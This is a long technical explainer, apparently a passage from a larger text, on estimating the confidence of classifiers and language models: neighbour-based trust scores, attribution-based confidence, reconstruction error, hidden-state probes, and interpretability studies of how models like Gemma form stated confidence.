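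In tests on five small datasets with three kinds of classifier, the trust score was better than the classifier's own confidence at identifying right and wrong answers. The advantage shrank as the researchers trained a network to higher accuracy. On three datasets of small images, the score brought little or no improvement, and the result on CIFAR-100 was essentially negative.

### Why distances can lose their meaning

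Images are difficult partly because distances become less informative as the number of features grows. Suppose every feature is an independent random number from the same normal distribution. The squared distance between two cases is a sum with one term per feature, so its standard deviation shrinks relative to its average as features are added. The standard deviation is 45% of the average with 10 features and 1.4% with 10,000. The nearest mole and the nearest melanoma are then almost equally far away, and the trust score is close to 1 whichever class the classifier predicts.

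Real photographs are less extreme, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and the images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. But pixel distance can still reflect the wrong differences. Moving the camera slightly changes many pixels although the mole is the same, while a mole and a melanoma on similar skin in similar light may differ in few pixels. Developers therefore often compare hidden states instead. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017) measures how densely training examples surround a new case, and changes the network's training to make these distances more suitable.

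However, hidden states can carry over the classifier's mistakes. A network that treats rulers as a sign of melanoma may place a harmless mole photographed next to a ruler among the melanomas, and its neighbours will support the wrong answer.

### Neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) looks for similar training cases at every layer of the network. It counts the neighbours whose label differs from the prediction and compares this count with the counts for calibration cases, as in conformal prediction. Suppose a three-layer network predicts "mole", and 6 of the 30 neighbours, ten from each layer, have a different label. If 8% of the calibration cases have at least 6 neighbours whose label differs from the case's own correct label, the prediction has a credibility of 0.08. The neighbours also serve as an explanation that a doctor can inspect.

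Credibility was below 10% on rotated or otherwise transformed images and on images from unknown classes, while an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. This suggests that credibility responds more strongly to unfamiliar inputs, but the two numbers measure different things. A credibility of 0.08 means that 8% of the calibration cases have no better support for their correct label than the new input has for its predicted label, not that the prediction has an 8% chance of being right.

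Searching every layer takes computation, and the developer has to keep the training data. Neighbours and output probabilities can also complement each other. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) combines the classifier's probabilities and a case's similarity to its nearest neighbours in each class into a single score.

### Changing the features that mattered

Attribution-based confidence (ABC) needs no training data, only the trained model. Jha, Raj and colleagues, in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), proposed it as a way to test whether a prediction survives changes to the features behind it:

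1. Compute an attribution for each feature, for example with Integrated Gradients.
2. Divide each attribution by the feature's value and ignore the sign. The attribution is roughly the value times the model's sensitivity to the feature, so this leaves the sensitivity.
3. Create many changed copies of the input by replacing features with a baseline value, such as black for a pixel. The more sensitive the model is to a feature, the more often it is replaced.
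4. Run the copies through the model. The confidence is the share for which the prediction stays the same.

For example, three features with the values 1, 2 and 4 and the attributions 3, 2 and 4 have sensitivities of 3, 1 and 1. If each copy changes one feature, 60% of the copies change the first feature and 20% change each of the others. If only changing the first feature alters the prediction, the confidence is 0.4. Choosing the features evenly would give 0.67, so ABC gives the more cautious estimate here.

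Jha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat. A printed patch makes the network classify the image as "banana", but hiding the pixels with the highest attributions often changes the label back to "yawl". Hiding the highest-attribution pixels in the original photograph does not change its label.

In another test, 70% of ordinary handwritten digits had an ABC above 0.85, compared with 26% of images of letters and 19% of clothing images. ABC therefore tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, but a threshold of 0.85 would still accept about a quarter of the letters, all of which a digit classifier gets wrong, and reject nearly a third of the ordinary digits.

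A correct prediction can also depend on a single feature. If only the top bar distinguishes a 7 from a 1, removing it changes a correct answer, while a wrong answer based on many misleading features may stay the same when one of them is removed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that a developer would have to justify the assumption that the attributions are accurate, and would probably need a separate monitor for the system's environment.

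Estimating confidence from explanations can also be circular. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018) points out that many attribution methods rely on the network's own confidence, which is often too high. It instead proposes removing parts of the input and measuring how much support the prediction loses among the deep nearest neighbours.

### Reconstruction error weighted by attribution

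Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, derive both an uncertainty estimate and its explanation from how well a network can rebuild its input. They treat the early layers of a classifier as an encoder, which compresses the input, and train a decoder to reconstruct the input from the compressed version. The reconstruction uncertainty estimate (RUE) is the sum of the errors over all features, where x(j) is the original value of feature j and x̂(j) the reconstructed one:

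RUE = Σ |x(j) − x̂(j)|

The decoder and the classifier learn from the same data, so both should do worse on unfamiliar cases. *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) therefore describes reconstruction error as a distance to the training set. This makes it similar to the neighbour methods, but it requires no search through stored examples.

RUE counts every feature equally, even one that the classifier ignores. The explanation-guided version, egRUE, weights each error by the feature's share of the attribution for the prediction:

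egRUE = Σ w(j) · |x(j) − x̂(j)|, with w(j) = |φ(j)| / Σ |φ(i)|

Here φ(j) is the attribution of feature j from Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many training cases as baselines. Each term of the sum is also the feature's uncertainty attribution. Here is an invented patient with three features:

| Feature | Reconstruction error | Weight | Contribution to egRUE |
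|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Smoking | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.0 (RUE) | 1.0 | 0.23 (egRUE) |

Blood pressure causes most of the reconstruction error, but smoking contributes most to egRUE because the prediction depends more on smoking. In a real example from the paper, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. His egRUE was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that a doctor would need to know how much the man smoked, not just whether he did. This is sensible, but the score shows only that the decoder reconstructed the feature badly and that the prediction relied on it.

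Wang and colleagues tested egRUE on two sets of health records from Singapore, one for lung cancer and one for colorectal cancer, and on images of retinas and blood cells. They compared it with seven other approaches, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the entropy of the output probabilities. egRUE had the highest AUROC for detecting errors on all four datasets, tying with entropy on colorectal cancer. Entropy is the most informative comparison on the health records because it needs no extra training and came close to egRUE or beat it:

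| | Lung cancer: egRUE | Lung cancer: entropy | Colorectal cancer: egRUE | Colorectal cancer: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for detecting errors | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Correlation with the loss | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| Error rate among confident predictions | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The AUROC difference on lung cancer is much smaller than the variation between runs (standard deviation 0.101 for egRUE). The paper's largest claimed gains, 151% to 330% in correlation with the loss, are relative to deep ensembles, which did unusually badly and had a negative correlation on the colorectal data.

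egRUE predicted errors on retinal images with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.757 for deep ensembles. However, more than a third of the retinal test images and half of the blood-cell images came from outside collections, which egRUE may simply have recognized. It distinguished retinal scans in the original collection from outside scans of the same conditions with an AUROC of 0.961, while no other method exceeded 0.742. The classifier probably makes more mistakes on outside images, so egRUE could predict many of the errors just by recognizing the source. The image results are therefore weak evidence of how well it predicts errors on familiar-looking cases.

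The attribution weights raised the correlation with the loss from 0.589 to 0.688 on lung cancer, from 0.542 to 0.602 on colorectal cancer and from 0.395 to 0.439 on retinal images. But with or without the weights, reconstruction error doesn't measure noise directly. A decoder can reconstruct a common patient record almost perfectly even if half the patients with that record have the disease. The paper's proof that reconstruction error bounds prediction error assumes invertible linear layers, but practical networks are usually nonlinear and discard information.

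### Uncertainty about the explanation

An explanation can have its own uncertainty, separate from uncertainty about the prediction. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for many randomly changed copies of an input. The formula's coefficients are the attributions, which vary with the random changes. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), fit this formula with Bayesian regression, which gives each attribution a range of plausible values. The range is wider when there are few changed copies or the formula fits the outputs badly.

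Suppose BayesLIME gives rain an attribution of 0.20 in the bus app, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.35, based on 100 changed inputs. With 10,000 changed inputs, the interval would be about a tenth as wide. This would be a precise estimate of how much the app relies on rain in LIME's linear approximation, but not of whether the bus will be late. The interval could be very narrow even if the app relied on rain far too much.

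The paper also tested whether more certain explanations are better. For 15 images of digits, the researchers chose the best explanation by either BayesLIME's measure of certainty or LIME's usual measure of fit, then hid the features it ranked highest. The 31 participants misread 30.7% of the digits when BayesLIME's top features were hidden and 25.7% when LIME's were, so BayesLIME had found somewhat more informative features. But the classifier had labelled all 15 images correctly, so the study can't show whether uncertain explanations accompany wrong predictions.

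Conformal prediction can also be applied to explanations. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) look for a part of the image that is enough to reproduce the model's prediction. For each calibration image, they give the model only the pixels whose attribution is above a threshold, and find the highest threshold at which its prediction stays the same. They then choose a common threshold low enough for about 90% of the calibration images and apply it to new images.

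The guarantee is that, for at least 90% of new images, the explanation includes all the pixels that were sufficient for the model's answer. Alkhatib and Lowry conclude that the explanation also reproduces the answer at this rate, but that seems to require a further assumption, since adding more pixels could change the answer. The guarantee applies whether the model's answer is right or wrong, and the calibration doesn't use the correct labels. The explanation's size also matters, as it does for prediction sets, because a poor attribution method can meet the target by keeping nearly the whole image.

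### Do unstable explanations mean unreliable predictions?

A prediction may be less trustworthy if a tiny change to the input produces a very different explanation. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. On ten tabular datasets, the researchers measured how much SHAP attributions changed between each case and slightly altered copies, and compared this instability with three estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. With the estimate from an ensemble, the rank correlation was positive on every dataset, ranging from 0.14 to 0.56. This makes sense near a boundary between classes, where a small change can alter both the prediction and the reasons for it.

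With an estimate based on neighbouring cases, the correlation ranged from −0.31 to 0.68 and was negative on three datasets. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the lowest correlation, on a wine dataset, rose from −0.31 to 0.52. Instability may therefore be more informative for cases similar to the training data. Far from that data, a model's output can change very smoothly, which keeps the explanation stable even though the model has no basis for its answer. Zhu and colleagues also compared instability with estimated uncertainty, not with actual errors.

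Explanations can also vary for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, review attacks that produce almost any attribution map the attacker wants while hardly changing the prediction. They also cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If methods typically disagree this much, their disagreement is weak evidence that a particular prediction is wrong. Random sampling adds more variation. In the wine experiment by Schiller and colleagues, it changed SHAP's rankings almost completely between runs.

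Stable explanations can be equally misleading. If a classifier mistakes rulers for signs of melanoma, its explanations may highlight the ruler every time. Before using instability as a warning, a developer should therefore take enough samples to remove most of the random variation and use AUROC to measure how well instability predicts actual errors. Measuring instability is worth the extra computation only if it catches errors that the output probabilities miss.

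## Reading confidence from a language model's internal states

A language model computes hidden states at every layer and token as it produces an answer. These states can differ between right and wrong answers even when the output probabilities indicate equal confidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect this difference. It takes very little extra computation, but the developer needs the hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model through a website usually don't provide.

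### Building a probe

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Give the model questions with known answers and collect its replies.
2. Label each reply 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Record a hidden state for each reply, such as the last layer's at the final token.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state.
5. Test the classifier on new questions.

The classifier is typically a logistic regression:

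confidence = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state, each standardized by subtracting its average over the training replies and dividing by its standard deviation. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the labels. The method is Platt scaling with thousands of numbers in place of one score. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, with standardized values 1.0, −1.2 and 0.5, and the weights were 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 with b = 0.4. The sum would be 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.05 + 0.4 = 1.85, and the confidence would be σ(1.85) ≈ 0.86.

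A probe can make its prediction before the model starts to answer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the hidden state at the last token of a programming task to predict whether the model's code would be correct. The probe still worked after the researchers removed the effect of prompt length, which could predict correctness if longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks. Length explained a small part of the result.

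### From P(IK) to semantic entropy probes

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version of the idea by fine-tuning Anthropic's language models with an extra output for P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The true P(IK) for a question is the share of the model's sampled answers that are right. Unlike a probe, fine-tuning can change the model itself.

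P(IK) trained only on trivia questions also helped to separate the arithmetic, story-completion and programming questions that the model could answer from those it couldn't, but it was poorly calibrated on them. It rose when the prompt included a text relevant to the question. Kadavath and colleagues point out that the model may have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than which ones it can answer itself, so they compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own performance than the other's, so at least part of the signal was specific to the model.

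In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), they gave the model true and false statements one at a time and recorded its hidden state at one layer. Judging whether a given statement is true is a different task from predicting whether the model's own answer will be right. Later studies found that a linear classifier could also separate true statements from false ones.

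*Semantic Entropy Probes* keeps the linear classifier but trains it to predict whether the model's semantic entropy is high or low. The developer can label the training questions by sampling the model's answers, without knowing the correct ones. However, like semantic entropy itself, the probe misses errors that the model makes consistently, which a probe trained on correctness might catch.

### Nineteen kinds of input

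Later probes differed in their inputs, labels and test questions, so it was hard to tell why some did better than others. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied these choices separately. They tested 19 kinds of input on five language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen-3-8B. The questions came from seven datasets: three short-answer, two yes-or-no and two multiple-choice. Each dataset provided about 1,000 questions, 80% for training and 20% for testing.

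Some inputs were hidden states, either the last one alone or an average over tokens and layers. Others came from the output probabilities or from attention, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current position. The Lookback Ratio, for example, compares the average attention to the prompt's tokens with the average attention to the answer's earlier tokens. If these averages are 0.03 and 0.01, the ratio is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75. Each layer has several attention heads that attend to tokens separately, and the probe gets one ratio from each head.

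Internal Variance compresses the model's computation much further, to three numbers. One is the entropy of the output probabilities, and the other two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers.

The table compares six of the 19. The two columns for familiar data show averages over all five models, and the transfer columns show results for Qwen-3-8B only.

| Input to the probe | AUROC, familiar data | ECE, familiar data | AUROC, new dataset with the same answer format | AUROC, new answer format |
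|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hidden state | 0.828 | 0.227 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Last hidden state | 0.819 | 0.216 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback Ratio | 0.824 | 0.208 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.154 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.753 | 0.185 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Entropy of the output | 0.583 | 0.326 | 0.389 | 0.421 |

On familiar data, more elaborate inputs rarely beat plain hidden states and attention. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network helped some of the weaker inputs but helped the strong ones little, and it generally made transfer worse. Most of the probes' benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers.

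Calibration was poor even on familiar data. With about 200 answers in each test set, chance alone would produce an average ECE of no more than about 0.07. Overfitting may explain part of the rest, since a probe with thousands of weights can fit 800 training answers too closely. This would explain why Internal Variance, with only three numbers, had the lowest ECE. A developer who wants to use a probe's output as a probability should therefore recalibrate it on held-out answers, for example with temperature scaling.

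The probes' performance also depended on how their training answers were labelled. Srey and colleagues compared labels from a language model acting as judge with labels from ROUGE, which counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer and so can mark a correct paraphrase as wrong. The judge agreed with a human on 94% of 100 answers from SciQ, a science dataset, while the usual versions of ROUGE agreed on only 55% or 56%. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC throughout. The test somewhat favoured these probes because it also used the judge's labels as ground truth, but the judge's agreement with the human suggests that their advantage is mostly real.

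On multiple-choice questions, asking the model for one sentence of reasoning before the answer usually made the probes worse, although the model's answers were no less accurate.

### New tasks and longer texts

The probes performed worse when the answer format changed. The Lookback Ratio did almost as well on a new dataset of the same kind, but fell almost to chance on a new format. Internal Variance did best on the new format because its performance hardly changed.

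Its lead may not hold for other models, because the inputs ranked quite differently with Gemma-3-12B. A probe given a single number learns little more than whether a high value is a good or bad sign, and this can reverse between datasets. Srey and colleagues found such reversals for both layer measures in Internal Variance. The entropy probe's AUROC of 0.389 on new datasets, worse than guessing, looks like another reversal.

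For a harder test, Srey and colleagues trained probes on about 7,000 short answers from all seven datasets and applied them to longer texts. Three models wrote about people, cities, films and other subjects. One language model split the texts into single claims, and another labelled each claim as true or false. The table shows the average AUROC over eight subject areas:

| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
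|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last hidden state | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Probe on the Lookback Ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Probe on each layer's highest probabilities | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Probe on Internal Variance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Entropy, without a probe | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

None of these probes beat plain entropy by more than 0.01 on any of the three models, a difference that could easily be chance, and entropy needs no labelled answers. There therefore seems to be little reason to use a probe transferred from short answers. The labels are a weakness of this test, because the labelling model had no reference text for these eight areas and relied on what it had learned.

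Labelled examples from the intended use helped far more. A probe on Qwen-3-8B's last hidden state had an AUROC of 0.78 on short biographies when trained on 256 claims from such biographies, and 0.55 when trained on the seven datasets instead.

A probe can use the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the text. Srey and colleagues passed Qwen3-8B's claims through a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and applied an Internal Variance probe to the smaller model's hidden states. The average AUROC was 0.69, about the same as with Qwen3-8B's own hidden states. This method is useful for checking a chatbot whose hidden states aren't accessible. The result also suggests that the probe mostly detected how plausible a claim was to language models in general, which is close to the alternative explanation that Kadavath and colleagues raised for P(IK).

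### Directions for known and unknown names

A probe's weights don't explain what in the hidden state distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. One candidate is whether the model recognizes the subject of the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for this signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large collection:

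x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c

Each direction d is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state x, and c is a constant list. Most of the amounts a are zero for any given token. The directions with nonzero amounts often correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic.

The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then scored each direction by the difference between how often it was active at the last token of known names and of unknown ones. A direction that is active for 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. They selected the directions with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, which excluded directions specific to films, for instance. In the smaller model, the direction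 for unknown names was active for the misspelled "Michael Joordan", while the one for known names was active for "Michael Jordan".

Ferrando and colleagues then used activation steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state:

new x = x + αd

They steered the smaller model's chat version on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the direction for unknown names made it decline nearly all of them. When they changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce this direction, it declined far fewer. They also steered with ten random directions for comparison. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss.

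Adding the direction for unknown names also reduced later layers' attention to the name. These layers normally use that attention to retrieve facts about the name, so the direction seems to interfere with recall as well as encourage refusal. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment added the direction at about twice the size of the hidden state, so it doesn't show how strongly the direction affects answers in normal use.

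A model can recognize a name without having the right answer, so the researchers looked separately for a signal of whether it had the right answer. In an older Gemma chat model, they found a direction that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. Its AUROC was 0.73, counting only cases where the model gave an answer. In ordinary text, the direction was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information.

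### How a familiar name can lead to a made-up answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more interpretable approximation of the network and used it to trace how patterns in its internal activity, called features, influence one another. They checked the results by strengthening or suppressing these features in the original model.

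In one language model, a group of "can't answer" features appears to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known names and known answers suppress it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no definitive record of him, but it answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing them for the question about Jordan sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical", which suggested uncertainty.

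This mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for known names and answers were weakly active, which partly suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

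The account is incomplete. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that their published examples are successes. The mechanism may therefore explain some made-up answers but not most.

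As the Karpathy example suggests, a probe can do well on its training questions by detecting familiarity if most of the wrong answers concern obscure people and most of the right ones concern famous people. It will then give high confidence to a made-up answer about someone famous. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues more generally that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A developer can test for this problem by computing AUROC separately on questions about famous people, including some that the model answers incorrectly.

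### Information that is present but not used

A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about correctness, but not that the model uses it. The developer fits the probe separately, and the rest of the network may not use what the probe detects. Even then, the probe can predict errors and so provide a confidence value, but it can't explain why the model is sure or unsure.

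*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, how well a probe can read the count from hidden states does not reliably show whether those states affect the model's answer. In the final layers, a probe could accurately read the count from the hidden states at the objects' positions, but changing those states did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, changing the states at the same positions did affect the answer, although a probe could read the count from them only poorly.

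Language models can also give a wrong answer even when the right one is readable from their internal states. In one difficult setting, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the last layer for cases where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. The probe identified the right candidate 74% of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) points out that such a result doesn't prove that the information was missing from the output scores. Suppose a model always gives "yes" a score of 2, and gives "no" a score of 1 when "no" is right and 0 when it is wrong. The model always answers "yes", but the score for "no" shows which answer is right. A fair test therefore compares the probe with a classifier fitted to the output scores. Srey and colleagues made a rough version of this comparison. On familiar data,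 the average hidden state had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.753 for the ten highest output probabilities, so the hidden states seem to contain some useful information that those probabilities lack.

To show that a model uses the information, researchers must change it and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. They can remove it, as in amnesic probing, a 2021 method that erases what a probe detects and measures the effect on the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the amnesic probing work found that a probe's accuracy need not correspond to how much the information matters for the task. Researchers can also add or replace information, as in steering. In either case, they need to compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter an answer.

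The intervention also has to work technically and affect the behaviour in question. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that reason in writing before they answer. Its main steering experiment failed a check set in advance, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it. In a second, exploratory experiment, swapping information inside the model often changed which candidate answer it mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap.

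A model can show low confidence by declining to answer or expressing doubt. Steering experiments by Ferrando and colleagues provide evidence that refusals depend on an internal signal for whether the model knows a name. They also asked the model whether it was sure that it knew a name, and it tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the direction for unknown names to the model's internal states during questions about known names lowered the score of "yes" relative to "no". Adding the direction for known names during questions about unknown names raised it slightly. The model's statements about its own knowledge therefore depend at least partly on the same signal.

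## How a language model produces the confidence it states

Most users can't see a language model's hidden states, but anyone can ask it how confident it is. The model writes this rating token by token, like any other text, so a stated confidence of 90% is informative only if the hidden states that produce it contain information about whether the answer is right.

### Ways of asking

Depending on the prompt, a model states its confidence as a number, usually from 0 to 100, or as a phrase from a fixed list. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses ten phrases that each stand for a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Each phrase is scored as the middle of its range, so "Highly likely" (0.8 to 0.9) counts as 0.85. When Google's Gemma 3 27B rated its own answers to TriviaQA questions, it had an ECE of 0.12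 and an AUROC of 0.71 with the phrases, compared with an ECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.73 with numbers from 0 to 100.

The prompt can ask for the confidence rating after the answer, when the model can judge what it wrote, or before it, when the model can only estimate whether it will get the question right. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* proposes asking for this estimate without asking for an answer, as a way to improve calibration. In the same paper's experiments, telling a model to answer as an expert or as a layperson changed its stated confidence but not its accuracy. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can give the rating at the very end, as in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

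A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six open-weight models and found that they gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers in a user's message. Because the answers were identical, the difference can't reflect their chance of being right. The models were less overconfident when their answers were presented as the user's.

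### On request or in advance

Kumaran and colleagues compare two hypotheses about when a model forms its confidence estimate. According to the just-in-time hypothesis, the model forms it only when asked, by combining information from the question and the answer. According to the cached retrieval hypothesis, the model forms it automatically while answering, stores it in its hidden states and retrieves it when asked.

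The order of the tokens makes it possible to test whether the model estimates its confidence before it is asked to. The main prompt contains the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, the instructions for rating the answer, and finally "Confidence:", after which the model writes its rating. A hidden state can't depend on later tokens, so if the one at the line break already contains an estimate of confidence, the model formed that estimate before the request.

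The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and ran their main experiments on Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They told the model to give its rating without any reasoning. They supplied the earlier answer as part of the prompt, so the experiments show what the model has computed after processing an answer, but not whether it was already computing this while choosing the answer's words.

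### Steering and patching

The first experiment used activation steering. To find a direction for confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took the average hidden state of 25 cases rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average hidden state of 25 cases rated "No chance". They then added this direction to, or subtracted it from, the hidden states for 200 other questions, at one token and one layer at a time. The change was between 6% and 15% of the hidden state's size.

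Steering at the line break moved the ratings up or down as intended, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also worked, most strongly at layers 30 to 35. Cached retrieval predicts this order, since the information has to exist at the line break before the model can use it at the colon.

The researchers also steered at the token just after the line break and at an earlier colon in the instructions, to check whether any disturbance of this size would do the same. Neither had an effect. Steering at the colon just before the answer also had no effect. The final hidden state at that colon determines the first word of the answer, so the rating doesn't seem to come directly from the state that selected the answer.

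The next experiment used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the representations of the answer's tokens with averages from other cases, so that the model could no longer tell what the answer was. Its ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original hidden state at a single token and layer and measured how much of the original confidence returned:

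recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Suppose the original confidence is 0.85, the corrupted confidence is 0.05 and the patched confidence is 0.25. The recovery is then (0.25 − 0.05)/(0.85 − 0.05), or 25%. In the experiment, restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the confidence, while restoring the next token recovered effectively none (−1.4%). Restoring the final colon at a late layer recovered nearly all of it, but this result is not very informative, because the hidden state there directly produces the rating.

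A recovery of 24.3% shows that the line break contains some, but not necessarily most, of the information behind the rating. The damaged answer was still affecting every other token and layer, which would limit the recovery even if the line break contained most of that information.

### Erasing, swapping and blocking

Patching tests whether a hidden state is enough to restore a behaviour, while ablation removes the information in that state to test whether the behaviour depends on it. In a version of ablation they call noising, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the hidden state at one token with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases, which erases whatever is specific to the current question. Noising the line break or the final colon partly disrupted the confidence ratings, but noising the token after the line break did not. A partial effect is hard to interpret because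 the model may have the same information at other layers or tokens.

The hidden state at the line break might also represent the content of the answer rather than an estimate of confidence. To test this, the researchers swapped that state between questions. Replacing the state of a question with a high confidence rating with that of a low-rated question lowered the rating, and the opposite swap raised it. As a control, they swapped states between questions with similar ratings. This disturbed the content just as much but had a smaller effect. They also matched the questions and answers by length.

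The swaps show that something at the line break affects confidence independently of the question, but it may not be an estimate of correctness. If a model gives higher ratings to answers about famous people, a signal of the person's fame would produce the same result in the swaps.

Finally, the researchers traced how the information travels by blocking attention between chosen tokens and counting how often the rating changed. Blocking the final colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to the token after the line break. The colon therefore doesn't seem to compute the rating directly from the question and answer.

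Blocking the colon's attention to the line break also made no difference with the original prompt, where more than a hundred tokens of instructions lie between the two and can carry the information. When Kumaran and colleagues shortened the prompt and asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the same block changed up to 21% of ratings, mainly at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer had a similar effect at layers 22 to 28. In the short prompt, information seems to pass from the answer to the line break and from there to the colon.

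Further tests with the original prompt suggest how much the line break contributes. Preventing every later token from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the line break could still attend to it, 40% changed. The line break is therefore an important route for information about the answer, but not the only one. The remaining information may pass through tokens in the instructions, which come after the request, so the model may still work out part of its estimate when asked. The researchers likewise conclude that cached retrieval is the dominant but not exclusive mechanism in these settings.

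### More than token probabilities

A model's stated confidence may depend on more than how probable its answer's tokens were. Kumaran and colleagues summarized those probabilities in six ways, including their average and minimum, which together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38% at layer 40, where it contributed most. But layer 40 comes well after the layers where steering worked best, so some of the information in that hidden state may not affect the stated confidence.

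The model seems to evaluate its answer using information beyond the token probabilities, but this doesn't make its stated confidence more accurate. The average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 of stated confidence.

Most of the results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The results for Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, were more mixed. Patching and swapping worked at the line break after its answer, but erasing the information there had no effect. Its confidence could also be read from the reasoning text, most clearly at the end, so the same information was probably also present elsewhere. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence cases to study.

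Kumaran and colleagues did not test small changes in each prompt's wording, or instructions to sound certain or uncertain. Such instructions might change the estimate itself or only how the model expresses it. They also did not identify which attention heads carry the information to the final colon.

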